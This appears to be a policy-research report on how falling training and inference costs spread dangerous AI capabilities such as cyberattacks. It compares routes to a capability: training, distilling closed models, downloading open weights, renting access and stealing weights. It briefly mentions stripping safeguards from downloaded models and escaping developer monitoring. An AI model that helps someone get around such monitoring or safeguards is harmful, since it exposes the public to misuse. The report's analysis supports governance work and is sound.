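# Training Costs, Inference Costs and the Spread of Dangerous AI Capabilities

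## What it costs to get a dangerous AI capability and to use it

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Running the trained model is called inference. A computer passes a request through the weights and produces an answer one word fragment, or token, at a time.

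A developer trains a model once and can then copy it for almost nothing, so the training cost does not grow with the number of users. Inference costs money every time, because each token needs its own pass through the weights. Both costs have been falling for years, at different speeds and for partly different reasons. Cheaper training lets more developers build models, while cheaper inference lets more people use them and lets each user do more. If a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, it matters a good deal which of these falling costs gives more people access to that help.

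Acquisition cost is what an actor pays once to get a model with a given ability, whether by training it, distilling it from a stronger model or downloading it. Running cost, or inference cost, is what the actor pays each time the model does a task, including the cost of hardware if the actor hosts the model.

Analysts price a training run by counting its arithmetic. One operation is a FLOP, and some laws count in the same unit: a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on the developer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn the count into dollars this way:

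cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, is estimated at 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. At 25 percent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second takes about 11 million chip-hours, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour.

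The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that about a tenth of it went into the final runs of models the company released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A latecomer who already knows which ideas work should be able to skip much of the experimentation and so spend a larger share on final runs, but the evidence for this is limited so far. Of two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax spent a larger share than OpenAI, about 23 percent, but Z.ai spent only 12 percent, and MiniMax's share could be nearly as low without its video models.

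### The best model and a given model

"The cost of AI" can mean two different things. Fixed-capability cost, which falls over time, is the lowest cost at a given date of reaching a fixed level of ability. Frontier cost, which rises, is the cost of training or running the best model of the day.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give a small example of the fixed cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips had become cheaper and better algorithms needed fewer operations. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an ability that some model has already shown. Running a model at a given level of performance also gets cheaper each year,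 by factors that range from about 3 to 1,000 in the earlier studies that *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost of a leading model's final training run had grown 2.4 times each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts the group's later data, finds that the cost of the most expensive run grew about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubled each year, which is at the slow end of the range Epoch AI had given. Total spending has risen faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, though this pays for serving customers as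 well as for training.

Heim and Pilz trace both trends to the same improvements. Groups with small budgets can now reach a level of capability they couldn't afford before, which the paper calls the access effect. The same savings let groups with large budgets build more capable models than any that exist (the performance effect). The price of the newest model is therefore a poor guide to who will soon be able to afford the previous one.

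### Dangerous capabilities and the people who might want them

Governments worry most about AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Cyber ability is easier to test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute counts how many steps a model completes. The network has no active defenders, so a high score does not show that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company. For legal and safety reasons, researchers avoid testing work on biological weapons directly and mostly measure harmless laboratory work that resembles it.

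Such an attack takes more than money. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* separates weapons that need scarce materials and heavy industry, such as nuclear weapons, from those that mainly need knowledge, such as biological and cyber weapons. Its main case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway. The cult had plenty of money, but it grew a vaccine strain of anthrax, which could not kill anyone, and failed with botulinum toxin because its members could not tell one natural strain from another. Its sarin was too impure to kill on the scale it wanted. The essay argues that a good enough model could have supplied the missing expertise.

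Experts disagree about how far that holds for biology. Some think most novices would still fail for lack of equipment, regulated materials and hands-on laboratory skill, whatever a model told them. Very few people want to start an epidemic, while a great many would like to steal money through a computer, so the same drop in price could add many cybercriminals and hardly any bioterrorists.

The possible users of a dangerous capability differ mainly in how much they can spend. States can afford almost any available capability. AI companies matter more as developers, who build the models and decide who else may have them, than as attackers. Criminal and terrorist groups, and individuals with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, mostly depend on models that others have built. Diffusion is growth in the number of actors who can use a given capability.

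### Five routes to a capability

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive way to get a dangerous capability. Developers need a supply of chips and skilled staff, but otherwise it requires the least permission from anyone else. Compute thresholds target this route.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs chips and a starting model, but avoids a large part of the work. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic had earlier disclosed that MiniMax alone had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

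An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download for free, run and modify, while a closed model is reachable only through an interface that its developer controls. The lag between a closed model first reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it was between four and seven months in AISI's recent cyber tests. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use it "only at the cost of compute", as AISI puts it, and can remove its safeguards unobserved, and the developer cannot recall it.

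Someone who downloads a model still needs a machine to run it on. The best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Larger models need several cards, which can be owned or rented.

Renting a model means paying for access by the token, and it requires little more than an account. AISI calculates that, at the developers' list prices, one 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (both closed models), $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far into the network than the others. The developer of a closed model can monitor renters, refuse their requests and close their accounts.

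The remaining route is to steal the weights from a developer's servers, which lets the thief run a closed model without the developer's monitoring. This mostly takes skill, which favours states, and no case had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. The thief then has the same costs as someone who downloaded an open model, and if the thief leaks the file, everyone else can get it free.

### Adding up the bill

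Doing *n* tasks by route *r* costs

A_r + n × R_r

where A is the acquisition cost and R the running cost. Anyone who hosts the model also pays a minimum hardware outlay, H, because a person with a single task to do still needs a whole machine. (To avoid counting that machine twice, its price belongs in H, and R then covers electricity, upkeep and any further machines.) An actor takes the cheapest route open to them. The word "open" matters, since a provider may have banned the actor or the developer may never have released the weights.

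Some invented round numbers show how either getting a capability or using it can be the larger cost. Suppose training a model with some harmful ability costs $100 million and distilling one costs $1 million. Running either model on rented chips costs $1 a task, while renting a closed model costs $5 a task. If the weights are public, a $4,000 machine can run them, also at $1 a task.

| Route | 1 task | 1,000 tasks | 10 million tasks |
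|---|---|---|---|
| Train | $100,000,001 | $100,001,000 | $110,000,000 |
| Distil | $1,000,001 | $1,001,000 | $11,000,000 |
| Rent | $5 | $5,000 | $50,000,000 |
| Download | $4,001 | $5,000 | $10,004,000 |

For someone who distils a model to do one job, nearly all of the cost is A, the $1 million spent to get the model. Cutting R, the cost of running each job, from $1 to 10 cents would save 90 cents. At 10 million jobs, R accounts for $10 million of the $11 million total, and the same cut would save $9 million. Renting is cheapest for light users, but hosting a free model becomes cheaper than renting after 1,000 jobs, and distilling one's own model does after 250,000.

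An individual with $10,000 whom every closed provider has banned cannot use the capability until a developer publishes the weights. A tenfold fall in the cost of distilling, from $1 million to $100,000, does not help, because $100,000 is still ten times this person's budget. Once a developer publishes the weights, the acquisition cost is zero, and the $6,000 left after buying a $4,000 machine pays for 6,000 tasks at $1 each. If the running cost then drops to 10 cents per task, the same $6,000 pays for 60,000 tasks.

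The developer still had to pay for training, but only once, and the cost for everyone else fell to nearly nothing on the same day. This is why the number of groups able to use a model can far exceed the number able to train one.

### Three candidate answers

Researchers and governments need to know which part of the formula has the largest effect on the result, because limits on training chips, limits on rented access and rules about releasing weights each affect a different part.

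Heim and Pilz argue that dangerous capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. Even if the leading companies never share a model, others can build an equally capable one once the cost of doing so falls within their budgets. The leaders have only until then to prepare defences, a window Heim and Pilz call a critical period. Some dangerous models, such as narrow ones that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, may need little compute. The argument rests on a simplified model in which every actor benefits equally from better chips and algorithms and keeps its spending constant. Heim and Pilz acknowledge that leaders could widen the gap by keeping their methods secret or raising their spending faster than the rest.

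The argument that cheaper inference spreads dangerous capabilities starts from the fact that almost nobody who uses a model has trained one. If most actors can already rent or download a capable enough model, acquiring one costs them almost nothing, and that cost can't fall much further. The price of each attempt then limits how many targets they can try and how long they can keep a model working on each. On this view, dangerous capabilities would keep spreading as existing models became cheaper to run, even if nobody trained another.

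Decisions to release model weights may matter more than training or inference costs. On June 16, 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Before the release, outsiders who wanted that level of capability had to pay for access through a company that could refuse them. Afterwards they could download it for free, although neither training nor inference had become cheaper that day.

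## How fast the cost of training to a fixed level falls

How far dangerous capabilities can spread through cheaper training depends on how quickly the cost falls. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and a research group has $250,000, which is 400 times less. The group would have to wait about 17 years to match the model if the cost of doing so halves every two years, but two years if it falls twentyfold every year. Published estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to train to a fixed level run from 3× to 60×, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI.

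### From dollars to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, derived the access effect and the performance effect from a small formal model. An actor spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware turns the money into a budget of b operations, and algorithms turn the operations into a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

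The function f_h is the price-performance of hardware, meaning how many operations a sum of money buys. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how good a model those operations produce if there is enough training data. Pilz and colleagues combine the two steps into f_c, so that p = f_c(i), where p is performance and i is the money invested. Performance is measured directly, for example by how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code, and it can appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

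Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance in each period than in the one before:

f_c^(t+1)(i) > f_c^t(i)

Both effects follow from this inequality. Someone who spends the same sum every year gets better performance, which is the performance effect. A level of performance that cost i* dollars last year costs less this year, because i* dollars now buys something better. Everyone whose budget lies between the new price and i* can train to that level for the first time, which is the access effect. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price.

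Pilz and colleagues follow a hypothetical "Capability X" through three kinds of actor: a large company at the frontier, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with a very small one. At first, nobody can train a model with Capability X. The large company can after one round of improvements, and the smaller company can after another. Eventually the individual or academic group can too, but by then the large company is well past X.

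Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to arrive in the same order. The biggest spenders on compute usually get them first, although a company that tests its models badly may not notice them. Meanwhile, the leaders can use their stronger models for defence, such as finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. This may not work in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with the help of a somewhat weaker one.

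The order can also break down, because some narrow biological models need little compute. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3 the same year. Leaders also lose their advantage when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now gains almost nothing, so followers catch up.

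Pilz and colleagues then relax the model's simplifying assumptions, such as constant spending and equal access to new methods. Investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, and those companies now publish less. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes widen the leaders' advantage, though others can narrow it by renting a model or by downloading or stealing its weights.

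The formula includes only training costs. It can show when a group becomes able to build a dangerous system, but not how much harm the group could then afford to attempt, because that also depends on the cost of running the system.

### The historical rate

Better algorithms account for more of the fall in training costs than cheaper chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware improves by about 1.3× a year and algorithms by about 3×. With the algorithmic improvement alone, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

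The 3× figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The test measures a model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a standard set of texts. Loss falls in a regular way as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D), and Ho and colleagues added a term for the passing of time, with t counted in years:

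L = (c₁ ÷ N^α) × e^(−g₁t) + (c₂ ÷ D^β) × e^(−g₂t)

The constants g₁ and g₂ measure how fast the loss falls each year when N and D stay the same. For data, a year of progress is equivalent to training on e^(g₂/β) times as many tokens, so the number of tokens needed for a given loss halves every (β ÷ g₂) × ln 2 years. The calculation for parameters is the same. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply, and the halving time for compute, T, follows from 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where T_N and T_D are the halving times for parameters and tokens.

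The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, by this estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. In the version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, the interval is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a fall of between 64× and 1.5× a year.

The estimate's data end in 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from post-training.

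### Catch-up since 2023

In December 2025 the AI governance researcher Aaron Scher measured catch-up progress directly. Scher used only the training compute estimates in Epoch AI's database that Epoch rated confident or likely. To measure ability, Scher used the Intelligence Index, a single score that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from many benchmarks.

Scher then set a threshold at every fifth point on the index. For example, 31 models scored 30 or more, and Scher kept each one trained with less compute than every earlier one. That left five models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, which form the compute-efficiency frontier for that level. Scher fitted a line to them with compute on a logarithmic scale, and it fell by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, or about 17×.

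The other thresholds gave very different slopes. Compute fell by 2× a year at 50 points, where the line is fitted to two models, and by 30,000× a year at 45 points. The median across all thresholds was 16× a year. Scher also averaged the slopes using subjective weights, with zero weight on thresholds of 50 points and above, and got 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×. Scher's final estimate, which also takes the rest of the literature into account, is about 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

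As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better on the benchmarks. An elevenfold fall in that time is close to the 60× trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had reached a lower figure with a more elaborate method. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability, C, and assumed that C rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

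C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×, each year. The weak point in this calculation is k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The k from Llama 2 alone implies a fall of 4× a year, while the k from Llama 3.1 implies 20×.

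They also left out models they knew were distilled, because a distilled model's own training run understates the compute behind it. Scher thought this exclusion was wrong for measuring catch-up, since followers will use stronger models to train their own whenever they can.

### Shah's objections

Google DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up but thought Scher's method was unreliable.

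Shah began with two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. A line that starts at such a model drops steeply as soon as a more efficient company catches up. Shah suggested separate figures for catching up with Llama and Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. Scher had already recalculated the slopes with one frontier model removed at a time, and then reran the whole analysis without Llama and Grok. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that the two models had not driven the result, but found it telling that removing them changed the average so much.

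The objection that the slopes are unstable was harder to answer. The rates at individual thresholds ranged from 1.15× to 30,000× a year depending on which compute estimates Scher included, and adding Grok 4 produced a figure with 17 digits. Part of the reason is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the 45-point level about a week after Grok 3 with far less compute. The method counts that difference as a week of progress, although Anthropic had been more efficient all along. Scher replied that this was a reason to distrust any single number, and that the low results were still mostly above 3×. That seems right, but the data support "well above 3×" much better than 60×, and the median is the safer summary because one extreme slope can't move it far.

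Shah also argued that the scores overstate how good newer models are, because developers tune their models to popular benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both points as limitations.

Shah and Scher disagreed more about reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Shah said training compute used to be a good stand-in for the whole cost of a model, but reasoning models move part of that cost to inference. Scher asked how reasoning models differed from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which everyone counts as progress. Scher also thought inference was too cheap to matter much to a malicious actor, citing an experiment in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah answered that the tasks worth watching are the hardest ones models can usefully do, and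 that inference costs do matter for those.

Scher's own pair of Qwen models supports Shah here. The newer model was 11 times cheaper to train, but it needed about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. At the hosting prices Scher thought most representative, running the index cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, an 11-fold increase.

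### Scoring the forecast

Scher's and Shah's written forecasts agreed fairly closely. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model from September 29, 2025, which scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Shah forecast that within a year someone would reach 65 points with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenfold fall, with an 80 percent interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23, a twentyfold fall, with a wider interval. Shah added that a forecast of index scores would probably overstate real progress, for the reasons already given.

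The year has ended, but nobody can score the forecast as written, because a score of 65 no longer means what it did. Soon after the exchange, Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of the index, which VentureBeat reported had dropped three well-known benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The new version lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to the AI news site The Decoder. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and in September it swapped in harder tests again.

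A model's score can change substantially between versions of the Artificial Analysis index. In mid-August, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models closely, reported scores that put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 53. Artificial Analysis lists the same model at 36 on the September version, where Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models then available, scores 53. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models, therefore warns that a change in score between versions may come from the tests as much as from the models.

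Someone could still settle the matter by running the 2025 tests on the small models of 2026 and estimating the compute used to train each. Qwen 3.8 27B is an obvious candidate, since Willison noted that it came within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. The rule that training compute is about 6 × N × D allows a rough check on the forecast. If the model uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 1.9 trillion training tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion. Training the smaller model on that many tokens would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well above Shah's range. But Qwen 3.8 27B may be much better than the level Shah named, in which case a smaller model could have met the forecast with less compute.

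### What the estimates count

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the estimates in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training. The ranges below are of different kinds, so they show only how wide the uncertainty is.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
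| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher (2025) | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted average), 20× (overall view) | 2× to 200× |
| Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Almost all of these figures come from looking back at models that companies chose to build, which can bias them. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 method treats every developer in a given year as equally skilled. But some have better algorithms than others, and their skill affects how much data and compute they use. The method understates progress if skilled developers tend to use more data, and overstates it if they scale up less because they are already ahead.

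Whitfill argues that the 2024 paper may overstate the rate of progress. Controlled experiments put β, the constant for how quickly loss falls with more data, at around 0.37, while the paper's estimate was around 0.04. Because the yearly rate of progress is g₂ divided by β, a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. The rate is an exponent, so correcting it would turn a fall of 3× a year into one of about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their dataset. Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks progress is several times a year, partly because different methods agree on that much. A simple comparison also supports this view. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge,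 which Ho estimates is a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

"Algorithmic progress" may also be a misleading name. Ho observes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10× a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency, but their designs are not that different. Much of the gain probably came from better data. Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic text with other models.

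Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, examines a case with known prices. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. That is a fall of about 2.5× a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better data 8×, better learning algorithms 5× and engineering optimisations 2.5×. The total is solid, but the split is only an estimate, and Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training such models.

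Who benefits from better data depends partly on whether the data is public. A small group can use a public dataset as easily as a large company can, as the nanochat project did. It can't use the expert-written data on which the leading companies spend billions of dollars, though it can get some of the value by distilling their models. When better data lowers the compute needed to reach a given level, the cost of producing that data offsets part of the saving on chips.

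The gains also appear to be larger for bigger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt older and newer training recipes and compared them at several sizes. Most of the improvements since 2017 gave small gains that didn't depend on size and together were worth less than 10×. But switching to the Transformer from the LSTM, the earlier standard design, saved about 8× in compute for an easy loss target and 29× for a harder one, and they calculate about 77× at the scale of 2017's training runs. In their reconstruction, this switch and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that developers with more compute have benefited most.

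*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar result from a separate team. Three improvements that work at any scale made a small model 3.5 times more efficient to train, while the Transformer and other methods that need large scale gave gains of 10 to 50 times. DeepSeek, a well-funded follower, used such methods to train its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on export-restricted chips. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1-405B.

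The scale evidence is also limited because, as Ho points out, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 10^18 FLOP and they extrapolated the results to 10^23. Even so, it fits the other evidence. Scher's fast rates come mainly from companies that spent millions of dollars matching models not much older than their own, while nanochat's much slower rate comes from a $73 run. Ho and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that there is no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones just by using every modern technique. Costs may therefore fall very fast for a company spending $5 million to match last year's best model, and much more slowly for an individual with $5,000.

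### The rising cost of the frontier

While the cost of reaching a fixed level falls, the leading developers' spending on training is rising. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated Epoch AI's figure of 2.4× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. They studied 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. For each model, they estimated the price of the chips, servers and networking, counted the value this hardware lost during the training run, and added the cost of electricity. Hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year because better chips keep arriving. Using cloud rental prices instead gave nearly the same growth rate, but costs about twice as high.

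GPT-4 cost $40 million by this measure. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, which is closer to what a newcomer faces if nobody will rent it the chips. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost.

More recent estimates of growth are similar. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, but they take this figure from Cottier and colleagues. Poleg's chart of runs up to July 2026 implies that the cost roughly doubles each year. Hardware improves much more slowly. Byrnes's 2026 breakdown uses Epoch AI's figure of 30 percent more operations per dollar each year, so better chips alone would cut the cost of a $100 million run only to about $77 million after a year.

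At the historical rates of improvement, 3× a year for algorithms and 1.3× for hardware, an actor with a fixed annual budget can do the equivalent of 3.9 times as much training each year as the year before. A leader whose spending also grows 2.4× a year can do 9.4 times as much. The actor with the fixed budget therefore keeps reaching levels that used to be out of its reach while falling further behind the leader, which are the two effects Pilz and colleagues describe.

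The next table shows this calculation for several rates of algorithmic progress, with the same hardware improvement in each. The last column shows how much longer a group with a fixed budget waits to match each year's best model than it waited to match the previous year's, assuming the cost of training a frontier model multiplies by 2.4 each year.

| Yearly fall in compute | Years until a $100 million model costs $100,000 | Extra wait added each year |
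|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.1 | 8 months |
| 10× | 2.7 | 4 months |
| 20× | 2.1 | 3 months |
| 60× | 1.6 | 2 months |

Anyone who forecasts when small groups will be able to train dangerous models, or sets a compute threshold that has to last, is in effect choosing a row of the table. The faster rows need the most caution because most of Scher's trend lines above 25 points cover less than a year, and a thousandfold fall takes a group down to budgets where new methods have so far brought the smallest gains.

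## How fast the price of running a model at a fixed level falls

Most people who use a model pay only to run it. To measure how fast that price falls, analysts choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a line through the prices on a logarithmic scale, where a steady percentage fall forms a straight line.

### One score, six models

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski et al., 2025), a study for Epoch AI, used this method on six benchmarks. One of them, GPQA Diamond, is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered 33 percent correctly. The data published with the study include the later models that reached this score at a new low price.

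| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Between the first release and the last, 640 days apart, the fitted line falls from $53.03 to $0.08, a factor of about 660. Over one year that is

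660^(365 ÷ 640) ≈ 40

so the price of GPT-4's level on these questions fell about 40× a year. The actual prices fell from $37.50 to $0.12, which works out at only 26× a year, and almost all of that fall came in the first 14 months.

The price falls at very different rates for other scores. The price of matching GPT-4o's 53 percent on the same questions fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 by December. The trend line for that score falls by nearly 900× a year, but it is based on four models over seven months. The slowest trends, including the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fall by about 9× a year. The steepest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

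### Later estimates

*The Price of Progress* is by Hans Gundlach, who also led the study of old and new training recipes, and three colleagues at MIT. They priced the whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price of those tokens, which takes account of the long outputs of reasoning models. The team recovered old prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted this equation:

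log(price of test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit function stretches out the differences between scores close to 0 or 100 percent, and t is time in years. β₁ accounts for the score, so β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model with a lower score and a higher price than an earlier one. By these estimates, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software projects.

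Gundlach's team gives three reasons why these rates are lower than Epoch AI's. It priced whole tests rather than tokens, its data start later and so miss the first rush of price cuts, and it had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark. The first reason is disputable, because Epoch AI found that the cost of running its evaluations fell about as fast as the price per token, according to a passage quoted on the blog Simian Words. But Epoch AI's data end in February 2025, when there were few reasoning models to check.

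The rate also varied with the models' ability. Among models grouped by GPQA score, the price fell 31× a year in the top group and 1.7× a year in the bottom one.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimated that, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score had fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. A summary of that report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), tracks the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. A version of OpenAI's o3 reached that score in January 2025 for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents. Prices fell 16× to 19× a year on mathematics and 7× to 10× on games.

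Roodman and Bye also found that the price falls more slowly the longer a level of ability has existed. It drops 66 percent a quarter at first, or 75× a year, but only 32 percent a quarter two years later, or 4.7× a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If the quarterly rate slows evenly between those two figures, the price falls about 37× in the first year and 9× in the second. The price of a hazardous ability would therefore fall fastest in the year after a model first showed it, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

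The lowest estimate, from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), covers the whole market. It draws on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and uses 4,605 benchmark scores to place models on a single scale of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 percent (1.7×) a year. An ordinary price index, which follows the price of each existing model, would have shown a fall of only about 7 percent a year, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead they release a better one at a similar price, so half of Zhu's decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini came out.

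Zhu also tested whether leaked test questions could distort the result, a worry Shah had raised about training costs. Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have got into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed. But under two of the three statistical treatments, the estimated factor by which prices fall each year shrank by 33 to 40 percent, enough to turn a 2× fall into a 1.2× or 1.3× fall.

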